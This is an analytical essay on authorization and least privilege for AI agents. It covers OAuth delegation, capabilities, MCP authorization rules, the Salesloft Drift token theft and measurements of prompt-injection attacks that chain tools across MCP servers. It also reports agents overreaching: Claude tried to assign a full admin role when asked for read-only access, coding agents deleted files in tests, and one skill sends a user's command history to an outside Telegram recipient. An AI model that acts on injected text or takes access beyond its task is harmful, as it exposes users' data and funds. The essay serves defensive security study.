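The case against using a model as the access check depends on whether engineers can predict its errors, reproduce them and rule them out with a fixed rule, rather than on how many errors it makes. A model may well make fewer errors than the person or program it replaces. GCOS was full of flaws, and in a study that Anthropic published with the Trajectory Labs results, human reviewers approved most of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked.

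When the office assistant has only a read-only token, the mail service refuses to send its messages, however persuasive the supplier's email is. If a bug lets a message through, an engineer can usually repeat the request, trace the fault to particular lines of code and correct them for every sender at once. Parameterized queries provided this kind of fix for SQL injection, a whole class of attacks that David C observes is now rare in websites, though that took a decade of breaches.

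A model has no faulty line of code that can be corrected. The same malicious email may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and more training only changes the odds. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On a fresh set of attacks, deliberately more malicious than anything in ordinary use, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The update reduced errors, but it also introduced new ones, and a correction that does this cannot rule out a class of error.

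Human judgement, like a model's, can't be fixed with a patch. Organizations have long compensated by setting fixed limits on what people can access, such as the limit on passenger lists in Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example.

Fixed rules enforce only what somebody thought to write down. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the step. An ordinary permission check would have allowed it if the account was entitled to assign that role. A model's judgement is useful for catching such cases, provided that limits outside the model still hold when that judgement fails. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

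## How authority passes between services and agents

A limit outside the model works only if the service that enforces it has the information it needs. Much of that information is lost when a request passes through several services, because each one receives a valid token but not what the user originally typed.

Suppose the user asks the office assistant, now at stage three, to pay a supplier's €1,200 invoice if the goods have arrived. In this firm, the assistant hands payments to a bookkeeping agent, which calls an outside payment service.

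| Step | Who proves their identity | Whose permission the call uses | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to office assistant | The user, by logging in | The user's | Nothing yet |
| Office assistant to bookkeeping agent | The assistant's client, with a token the user approved | The user's, within the token's scopes | The condition about the goods, and any record of which emails the assistant read |
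| Bookkeeping agent to payment service | The bookkeeping agent, with a service account | The firm's, for any invoice | The user's name and the assistant's part in the request |

The assistant's message to the bookkeeping agent contains an invoice number, an amount and a bank account. The message would look the same if the assistant had forgotten to check the delivery, or had copied the account number from a forged email. The payment service accepts the payment because the bookkeeping agent's token is genuine and covers payments. By then the request has passed three checks, none of which compared the payment with what the user asked for. The payment may fall outside what Ji and colleagues call T_q, the minimal set of actions the request requires, but none of the services has a copy of T_q to check it against.

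The assistant could send the user's exact words with the payment. That would help an auditor later, but the payment service would have to interpret the words to apply them, and trust the assistant to have copied them faithfully. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists among its open questions how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

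### Impersonation, separate identity and delegation

If the bookkeeping agent impersonates the user, its token identifies only the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension of OAuth by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation to mean that the agent is indistinguishable from the user within the rights the token covers. The token may still be limited in scope or time, or to a single use. The user's own payment limit applies, so nobody gains permissions by going through the agent. But the payment service's records will show that the user paid the invoice. A firm that wants lower limits for agents than for people can't set them in the payment service, because the service can't tell the two apart.

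Giving the agent its own identity makes the records accurate. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that other services need to recognize. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials cryptographically tied to it. They call static API keys, in effect long-lived passwords for programs, an antipattern because they don't identify who is using them and are difficult to replace. They also forbid giving the model access to any credentials, so that an attacker cannot get the model to disclose them.

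When an agent has its own identity, its permissions have to cover the needs of everyone it serves. If a bookkeeping agent may pay any invoice in the firm, an intern who can send it messages can in effect pay any invoice, unless something checks who is asking. That makes the agent a potential confused deputy. A separate identity is better suited to work that runs without a user, such as a nightly filing job. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), by an industry coalition for AI security, makes a similar distinction between agents that run from start to finish with no active user and agents that carry a user's identity and intent into the workflow.

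Delegation preserves the identities of both the user and the agent acting for them. The bookkeeping agent sends an authorization server the token it received, which identifies the user, and its own token, and specifies the payment service as the destination. The server can reply with a token that identifies both parties, which Jones and colleagues call a composite token. The payment service could then apply both parties' limits. If the user may pay up to €5,000 and the agent up to €1,000, the service would refuse the agent's €1,200 payment and leave it for the user to make.

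A composite token can also record a whole chain of delegation, which would show the payment service who acted for whom, including the office assistant's part in the request. The token still would not contain the user's condition about the goods.

Exchanging tokens also makes permissions harder to withdraw. The new token is largely independent of the old one, so revoking the user's token does not automatically revoke the bookkeeping agent's. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation to pass revocations on. Short token lifetimes reduce the problem, and the token in their worked example lasts one minute.

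### Standards for agent identity

A delegated token is the best of these arrangements for an agent acting for a user, but companies have not agreed on a standard format. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards define no consistent way to represent the acting party across token types, or to record what type of entity it is. A payment service at one company may therefore be unable to interpret the delegation chain that another company's agent supplies.

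McGuinness's text is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and several people have proposed solutions to this problem. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions so that evidence of the user's consent can accompany a request through several hops. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), an earlier proposal for agents that act on a user's behalf, expired in February without becoming a standard.

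The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it, and by September the group's own version had replaced it. Its original authors work for companies that include Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI, which probably improves its chances of wide use. The draft calls the agent's task a mission and relies on a planning step to translate it into permissions before the agent requests any. How to do that translation is out of scope, although it is the step that matters most for least privilege.

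NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to handle delegation, how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, and how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They limited the project to agents inside enterprises and set aside external agents from untrusted sources. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and describes NIST's demonstration project as still planned. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, also treated delegated authority as a long-term question in an October 2025 whitepaper.

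### Ambient authority and capabilities

A scope such as "make payments" would remain a weakness even with an agreed format, because it applies to whatever payment the agent requests, just as the Tymshare compiler's license applied to whatever file it was told to write. Such a scope grants ambient authority, even if the token also identifies the user.

The number of unneeded rights grows when one token covers several services. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, a client that requests several scopes for several services is asking for every scope at every service. Suppose an agent needs to read the invoice archive, read the delivery records and write to the payment service. It needs three rights, but a single token with "read" and "write" at all three services would give it six, including the right to alter the delivery records.

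A capability removes that excess by tying permission to a particular object. For the €1,200 invoice, the capability might allow one payment of up to that amount to the account the firm already has on file for the supplier. If the bookkeeping agent had no other authority, the payment service would reject a payment to anyone else, however convincing the email that suggested it. The intern's messages would also no longer be enough to trigger a payment, because the authority to pay would have to arrive with the request.

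Capability systems usually require that authority may shrink but not grow when it is delegated, a rule engineers call attenuation. The user can pass the office assistant only permissions the user has, and the assistant can pass the bookkeeping agent only permissions it received, so no agent in the chain can have more authority than the user. The service account in the invoice example breaks this rule because the bookkeeping agent's permission to pay any invoice did not come from the user.

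In token exchange, the authorization server decides whether the new token carries less authority than the original. Jones and colleagues write only that the new token might be narrower, and the exchange itself does not enforce this. In *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, Kumar (2026) proposes a more specific use of the standard, in which each exchange is used to reduce the agent's authority.

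Capabilities would have protected Tymshare's billing file because the compiler's code determined which reference to use for each purpose. In an agent, the model chooses the reference for each purpose by reading text. Suppose the accounts department gives the office assistant forty capabilities, one for each unpaid invoice. A malicious email cannot create another capability, but it can lead the model to pay an invoice that the firm is disputing. The payment service will accept the capability for that invoice because it is valid.

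The possible damage depends on all the capabilities an agent holds at the time, so forty narrow ones may be little better than one broad scope. Capabilities help most when the agent holds only those it needs for its current task, but someone or something still has to work out which those are. The client should also keep the capabilities and show the model only labels for them. In many such systems, anyone who has a capability can use it, so a model that could read one could also leak it by copying it into an email.

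### What MCP requires

The current Model Context Protocol specification uses scopes and is designed to keep them few. When a client first connects, the server should specify which scopes the operation needs, and the client should request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope on the server's published list.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* justifies this fallback because a general-purpose client seldom has enough information about a service to choose among its scopes, so the user and the authorization server can decide at the consent screen. The published list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic functions need, but the guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a developer makes that mistake and also omits the initial hint, clients will request every scope at once. According to the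 guidance, users decline requests that list too many scopes, but some presumably click "accept" to get on with their work.

The rule that a client keeps its old scopes when it requests a new one makes grants accumulate, but it also prevents repeated approval requests. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, the software company's account of building this feature, describes a client library that requested only the new scope. When an agent with permission to read employee records tried to change one, the library replaced its read permission with write permission. The next read failed, so the library replaced write with read, and the browser kept reopening to ask for approval. Requesting the old and new scopes together ends this loop. The larger grant does not violate attenuation, because the extra authority comes from the authorization server, not another agent.

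The additional request concerns only scopes. *MCP*, a post by WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a production database under a scope its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, but MCP gives the server no standard way to require a human to confirm they are still present.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server to forward the client's token to another service. The server must obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server. If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who compromised one of them could use the token at the others. Forwarding also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the receiving service may record the wrong party as the source of a call. But the rule does not specify whose permissions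 the separate token carries, so a server can comply and still use an overly powerful service account.

### How many servers check at all

These rules apply only where developers implement authorization, which MCP leaves optional. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29.00% used static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

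Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July for *Exposed by Design* and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, which includes servers protected by an API key, since those also lack OAuth. The samples differ in size and in how the researchers found the servers, so the gap does not show that security got worse.

Both studies count every server equally, however much it is used. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were experiments. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which the owner had mistakenly put online without authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

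Using OAuth does not guarantee a sound implementation either. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one. They could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, and had to leave out those behind strict corporate access controls, so the result may overstate the problem at large firms. Flaws in automatic registration were the most widespread, affecting 96.6% of the 119. MCP's July version discourages that method and keeps it only for compatibility. As in the invoice example, 81 of the 119 servers used delegated authorization to reach another service.

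### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 showed how much access stored tokens can give an intruder. Customers of Salesloft, a sales software company, connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the breach, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the intruder used stolen Drift tokens from August 8 until at least August 18 to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Salesloft said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the intruder had obtained customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

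Google's report mentions no prompt injection, and the theft would have worked equally well if Drift had been an ordinary program with the same tokens. The case therefore shows the effect of stored delegated authority alone. Each customer had approved a connection to one supplier, and that supplier's collection of tokens gave the intruder access to hundreds of companies. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had received valid tokens. Separate identities did not prevent the theft, but they helped afterwards, because customers could follow Google's advice to search their Salesforce logs for unusual activity under the Drift connection's user account.

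The limits on each grant contained part of the damage. The intruder also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, not to others in the same companies.

The intruder searched the records exported from Salesforce for other credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud services, which endangered systems that the tokens themselves could not reach. Larsen and colleagues judged that finding these credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. A token that can only read support cases may thus lead to control of a server if a customer once pasted an administrator's password into a case.

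Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on August 20, twelve days after the first known misuse. Shorter lifetimes for access tokens would not by themselves have cut off the intruder sooner. According to The Hacker News, the intruder also stole refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Kasselman and colleagues favor credentials that work only together with a private key, so that a copied token is useless on its own. That would help if Drift kept the key somewhere the intruder could not reach, but one supplier would still have access to hundreds of companies' systems.

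## What each added connection does to the risk

One approved connection to Drift was enough to expose a customer's data, so how many connections a customer had explains little of that breach. It helps to decide what to count before asking how an added connection changes the risk.

### Counting tools, servers and paths

The simplest measure is the number of tools an agent can call. Servers are easier to count, because users usually connect a whole server at once, but one server may offer a single tool and another more than sixty. A third option is to count paths, the ways text from an untrusted source could lead to a sensitive operation, such as a payment or the release of private data. Paths are the hardest to count, but counting them comes closest to measuring the risk.

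If any tool's result can influence how the agent uses any other tool, n tools form n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The order matters because a mailbox that influences payments is more worrying than the reverse. Five tools form 20 pairs and 50 form 2,450, so ten times as many tools make over 120 times as many pairs. Adding a tool to n existing ones creates 2n new pairs, since the new tool can come before or after each of the others. The sixth tool adds 10 pairs and the fifty-first adds 100.

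Most of these pairs are harmless. A leak typically needs an untrusted source of text, a store of private data and a channel that leads outward. With s sources, d stores and o channels, there are s·d·o possible routes for a leak. Two sources, two stores and one channel give 4 routes, while four sources, five stores and three channels give 60. In the larger system, one more source would add 15 routes, one more store 12 and one more channel 20. If any of the three numbers is zero, there are no routes. This is the idea behind the Rule of Two, a design guideline.

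At stage two, the office assistant reads text from outsiders in mail and calendar invitations (s = 2) and can access three private stores: the calendar, the mail and the shared files (d = 3). It cannot send anything by itself, so it has no routes. At stage three it can send mail, which gives 2·3·1 = 6 routes, not counting payments. If the firm then connects a customer chat service, that one connection adds a source, a store and a channel, which raises the count to 3·4·2 = 24. A currency converter from a trusted provider would add pairs but no routes, as long as the assistant sends it only amounts.

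Route counts leave out overreach, which can happen without an untrusted source. An agent that never reads untrusted text has no routes, but it can still delete the only copy of a file, as coding agents did in tests by Qu and colleagues. The number of sensitive operations the agent can perform is probably a better measure of the risk of overreach.

### Harmless tools that are unsafe together

Pairs of tools matter because the safety of one can depend on the other. Suppose tool A saves data in a shared place and tool B acts on that data. B checks every request it receives but not the saved data, because its developer assumed that only trusted people could write it. Although each tool is safe by itself, together they let anyone who can influence what A saves influence what B does, bypassing B's check. This is possible because A has permission to write where B reads.

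In ordinary software, a reviewer can often find such a link by tracing which functions call which others. In an agent, the link between A and B exists only when the model calls one after the other, so the source code of the two tools contains no line that connects them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that the sequence of calls emerges while the model works, from a context that includes untrusted data.

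*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCAN-MCP, a system that looks for these links. It uses language models to summarize what each tool takes in and does, then checks whether the first tool in every ordered pair on a server could feed or enable the second. Fixed rules keep only chains that begin with untrusted input, end in a potentially harmful operation and contain at most four tools. Some limit is necessary because five tools can form 200 ordered chains of two to four different tools, and 50 tools can form more than 5.6 million.

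Examining only pairs of tools is cheap. On a server with 22 tools, which form 462 pairs, SCAN-MCP cost about $0.0004 per pair. At that rate, examining all 2,450 pairs of 50 tools would cost about a dollar.

Zha and colleagues ran the system on 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports of suspected flaws, each with a proposed demonstration, and 8,422 of them (31%) involved chains of tools. Most of the reports are unconfirmed. In an isolated environment, analysts tested the 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains.

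The last tool of each confirmed chain, when run without the earlier ones, produced the harmful effect in none of the 19 cases. This is good evidence that the flaws came from the combinations, and a reviewer who examined only the final tool could easily have judged it safe.

The 31% describes SCAN-MCP's reports, so it does not mean that 31% of servers or tools have such a flaw. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine of the 100 servers. SCAN-MCP also misses some real flaws. With certain filters switched off, it reported 96 chains on the same 100 servers, and analysts confirmed 27 of them. The analysts' check is weak evidence about large servers, because servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9% of all chain reports but none of the 20 that the analysts tested.

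SCAN-MCP examines each server separately, so it does not cover links between servers. An office assistant usually connects servers from several companies, whose developers have no reason to test their tools against one another's. Even within a single server, it can be unclear who should fix a chain. One confirmed chain, in a widely used server for controlling a browser, let a file from the user's machine reach an outside website. The vendor first considered the report out of scope, then fixed the problem about two weeks later.

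### How common the pieces are

A route across several servers needs a source, a store and a channel. In *Mind Your Server*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted how many public MCP tools could fill each role. They started from 12,700 servers but could connect to only 1,360, which offered 12,230 tools. The first version of the paper puts 5,666 tools, about 46%, in at least one of the three roles, but the revised version, *Parasites in the Toolchain*, gives 8.7%, or about 1,060 tools.

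For the first count, three language models read descriptions of what each tool was supposed to do, and a tool counted only if all three agreed. For the second, Zhao and colleagues also ran the tools to see whether they worked as described. This reduced the number of servers with at least one risky tool from 1,067 to 370, and the number with all three roles from 93 to 2.

Mislabeling explains only a small part of this drop, since human reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the labels the models had assigned from descriptions. A tool could also drop out because nobody could run it. About 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to obtain, for example because signing up required a credit card or proof of employment, and others depended on databases or desktop programs. The 8.7% is therefore probably closer to a minimum and the 46% to a maximum, but 8.7% is the figure to use for what tools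 demonstrably do.

Even the lower count includes 128 servers that can bring in outside text, 155 that can read private data and 96 that can send data out. Connecting all of them would create about 1.9 million routes, counting each server once per role. Nobody does that, so a user's own risk depends on the handful of servers that one agent has connected at the same time. The count across the whole marketplace shows how easily a user could assemble a route.

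### Whether anyone can check every path in advance

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure can determine, for every access-control system, whether a given permission could ever reach the wrong party. A security officer can still use a scanner to find some dangerous chains.

The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman model uses the same kind of table of users, files and rights as Anderson's reference monitor, and adds commands that change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a user or file. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that did not contain it before. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands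 can leak it.

The proof uses an access-control system to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A line of users, each of whom owns the next, represents the machine's tape. The rights that each user holds over itself record the symbol on that part of the tape, and an extra right marks the machine's position and state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. One particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always predict whether this right will leak could also predict whether any program will ever finish, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible.

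This proof relies on commands that perform several steps at once and on an unlimited supply of new users. It also leaves open whether a particular system is provably safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, since they only need to work on individual or restricted cases.

Several restrictions make the question decidable, meaning that some procedure always answers it correctly. One restriction limits each command to a single step. Harrison and colleagues considered this unrealistic, and their own model of Unix breaks the rule because creating a file takes two steps. Another forbids creating new users and files, but the problem is then complete for polynomial space, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems. Real computers have limited memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle,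 though finding the answer might take far too long.

For some realistic systems, the safety question is decidable. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara studied the Graham-Denning scheme, an early design in which owners decide who may use their files. They found a procedure that decides safety in time that grows with the cube of the input size, and they call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) examined a modern American access-control standard. Under mild assumptions the question is decidable there too, but it is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Their improved procedure performs worst when roles exclude each other, a precaution against fraud that might, for example, stop the person who prepares a paycheck from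 also authorizing it.

Even when no procedure can determine whether a system is safe, engineers can still search for a leak. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes heuristic methods that look for a sequence of commands that causes a leak. Finding such a sequence shows that the system is unsafe, but the system may still be unsafe if the search finds nothing. A clean result from SCAN-MCP is also inconclusive.

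The 1976 theorem is relevant to agents mainly when their permissions can change. For example, a client may request more scopes, a server may add tools, or an assistant may be able to share a folder with someone new. If a firm fixes the tools and grants before a task begins and nothing can change them during the task, it can list the assistant's permissions, although the list won't show how the model will use them.

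*SoK* (2025) uses the same kind of argument on that second question to prove that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions on every input. This limits only prediction. A mail service can still refuse to send messages under a read-only token, because it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a similar limit for written agent policies, which can't be analyzed automatically if they are arbitrary. A restricted policy language avoids this problem and can still express useful rules, such as a cap for each recipient.

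In the 1976 paper, Harrison and colleagues proposed deleting trusted users from the table before the analysis, so that their legitimate power to share files would not count as a leak. Li and Tripunitara point out that this is a mistake, because a trusted user who initiates nothing can still serve as an intermediary. An AI office assistant is in that position whenever a supplier's email influences what it does. A firm that left the assistant out of its analysis because it trusted it would overlook the risk of the assistant acting as a confused deputy.

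### What additional servers did in tests

None of this measures how often attacks succeed when an agent has more connections. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 attack scenarios against agents connected through MCP and against agents that called equivalent tools directly, using the same hostile text and prompting for both.

Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 19.7% of the time with direct calls and 61.3% with MCP. The success rate rose from 31.2% to 47.8% for hostile text in retrieved content, and from 28.4% to 52.1% for manipulated tool responses. The paper's summary says that MCP increases attack success by 23–41%, but the increases in its table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points.

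Maloyan and Namiot attribute the cross-server result to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers, whose outputs all enter the same model context. This explains why such attacks are possible, but it is a weaker explanation of why they worked three times as often as with direct calls, since an agent that calls its tools directly normally also reads all the results in one context.

The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, and examined an early version of the MCP specification. Newer models resist prompt injection far better, so the percentages are a poor guide to a system set up today. The comparison between configurations is more likely to still hold, although nobody seems to have repeated it with current models.

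The same study varied the number of connected servers while an attacker controlled one of them. The last column of the table below shows what would happen if each added server turned a fifth of the remaining failures into successes.

| Connected servers | Attacks that succeeded | Success rate under the one-fifth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% (starting point) |
| 2 | 58.4% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 66.6% |
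| 5 | 78.3% | 78.6% |

The fit is close. If each of the n(n − 1) pairs had contributed as much as the step from one server to two implies, the success rate at five servers would have been about 95%. The slower growth makes sense because only the n − 1 pairs that start from the compromised server help this attacker. Four measurements are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the risk from one bad source grows roughly in step with the number of servers until it nears its ceiling. The number of pairs would be the better guide if every new server were also a possible source of attacks.

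### From more paths to more risk

In those tests, more connections meant more successful attacks. Another of Maloyan and Namiot's experiments suggests that the paths between servers were responsible, because it varied the flow of data between servers without changing how each server's own tools were isolated. With no restrictions, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. When data could pass between servers only with the user's agreement, those rates fell to 31.7% and 87.4%. When no data could pass between servers, the attack success rate fell to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. Many of the paths an attacker could use were evidently ones the agents needed to do their work.

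A larger count doesn't always mean a larger risk, because many pairs have no link. In the 100 servers that Zha and colleagues studied closely, SCAN-MCP made 9,871 decisions about ordered pairs and found no link in 79% of them. A link that the user's tasks never use can still be harmful, since hostile text can lead the model to make calls that the user would never have requested. Connections that no task needs are the obvious ones to remove first, because they can add paths and removing them doesn't stop any task from being completed.

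Complete routes also differ in how often they leak data. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains from popular tools, each with a source, a store and a channel, and tested each chain ten times with automatic execution switched on. Private data got out in 36 of the 100 runs. One chain succeeded eight times and another never did, although a count of routes would score them the same. The tools in the failed chain retrieved web pages, looked up work plans and published the names of music collections. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the tools' functions were too unrelated for the model to use them together naturally.

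The choice of model made an even larger difference. Zhao and colleagues ran one chain with several models, in up to five client applications and with three styles of hostile text. DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted in all 75 runs. The number of connections was the same throughout. All four models date from 2025, and 75 clean runs of a single chain do not guarantee safety. Still, a firm might reduce its risk more by replacing a weak model with a strong one than by disconnecting half its servers. The routes would remain, and an attack that worked on the new model could use any of them.

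The risk depends more on what each connection can do than on how many there are. Fifty tools that look up exchange rates or public holidays from trusted providers form 2,450 pairs, but they include no private store and therefore no complete route. A single tool that runs arbitrary commands on the user's machine forms no pairs, but it may complete a route alone because it may be able to fetch outside text, read private files and send them away. From tool descriptions, Zhao and colleagues identified 16 tools that could fill all three roles, all of which ran commands. When they ran the tools, they confirmed two.

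## How broad a permission is, and whether agents choose the narrow one

To compare agents by what their connections can do, an administrator needs a measure of how much each grant allows.

### Footprint and harm

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines a grant's footprint using the tables in which Google and Microsoft list what each scope allows. For a scope s, M(s) is the set of operations that the vendor lists for it. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its footprint A(F) is the union of their operations:

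A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every scope s in F

A task T is also a set of operations. The grant is sufficient if it covers every operation the task needs (T ⊆ A(F)).

Suppose the office assistant's mail service offers a "read mail" scope with four operations (list, search, open and download) and a "manage mail" scope with those four and six more, such as send and delete. To find and open a supplier's message, the assistant needs only search and open. "Read mail" grants two operations the assistant doesn't need, and "manage mail" grants eight. Granting both scopes allows the same ten operations as "manage mail" alone, so the number of scopes is a poor guide to a grant's breadth.

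The breadth of a permission also depends on how many objects it covers. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding assistant that uses an older type of GitHub token with the broad `repo` scope. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works in all of them, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two. Xu's tables leave out this kind of excess because they list operations but not the objects those operations apply to.

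A footprint shows what the holder can do but not how much harm would result. One operation that deletes the payroll can do more damage than a hundred that read public holidays. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* suggests weights for the power of an operation, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The weights deliberately ignore confidentiality, so reading a public page and reading a medical record get the same weight. The paper accounts for sensitive data separately, by restricting how that data can be combined with untrusted text and outward channels.

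If the footprint of permission G contains that of permission F, or A(F) ⊆ A(G), the holder of G can do everything the holder of F can, so G is at least as dangerous as F. When neither footprint contains the other, someone has to judge which operations matter more.

### Permissions that nobody uses

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites findings that accounts in cloud systems use only 1% of the permissions they hold, and that 99.8% of automated workflows on GitHub have more access than they need. Neither figure comes from a study of agents, and they aren't measures of the same thing, since the first is a share of permissions and the second is a share of workflows.

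The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. The report counts over 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms and rates more than half of them high-risk because they could leak data or disrupt a service. More than half of all accounts, counting both people's and programs', had access to everything. That helps explain the low figure, because an account with all 40,000 permissions would have to use 400 different ones to reach 1%. Accounts belonging to programs, the closest equivalent to an agent's service account, used less than 5% of their permissions.

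The report promotes a product that Microsoft was selling to trim permissions, and it doesn't explain how the average was calculated. A permission that nobody has used recently, such as the right to restore a backup after a failure, may still be necessary.

Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives a figure of 2% for the following year, but this may not be an improvement. The report refers to 51,000 permissions granted to 209 million accounts, which makes sense only as a count of different kinds of permission. The 2% may therefore be the share of those kinds that anybody used, not the share that a typical account used, though most permissions went unused on either reading.

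The GitHub figure has a simpler explanation, because it reflects one company's default setting more than hundreds of thousands of separate decisions. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test or publish code. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, and 99.8% of them could change the code in their repository, although most such automation only has to read it. GitLab, a competitor, did not give write access by default for projects it hosted itself.

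Developers have been slow to replace the default permissions. Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* compares two versions of the same 18,938 workflows from popular, active projects. The share that declared no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. Only 9.5% of the later versions set permissions separately for each job, the practice closest to least privilege. GitHub promoted better security habits throughout this period, so a vendor's default probably matters more than its advice.

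*Lost in Permissions* (2026), a study of more than 8,000 third-party apps for Microsoft 365, finds that over-privileged access is also common among these apps and that disclosure of permissions is inconsistent. The apps can request access to a firm's mail, files, calendars and chats. The study looks for apps whose permissions are unusual for their declared purpose, so it may miss excessive permissions that are normal for a whole category of apps.

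### Skills that do more than the user asked

The figures so far describe the permissions that accounts and programs hold, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, measured what agents do when they use skills. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that guides an agent through a kind of task. Skills typically run with the agent's own permissions, so a badly designed skill can use anything the agent can access.

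One skill tracks periods of concentrated work and charts them. A user who asks for the last seven days expects the agent to read some local records and show the chart. The skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect network settings and the user's command history.

Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorize it or if the task can succeed without it. To check the second condition, their system runs the task twice, once normally and once with the action removed or disabled. A language model then judges whether the second run still does what the user asked. This test approximates T_q, the minimal set of actions in Ji and colleagues' definition of privilege escalation. Identifying T_q exactly would require an all-knowing judge. The approximation can fail when actions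 are redundant. If a skill reads the same record from two places, each read looks unnecessary because the task still succeeds with the other.

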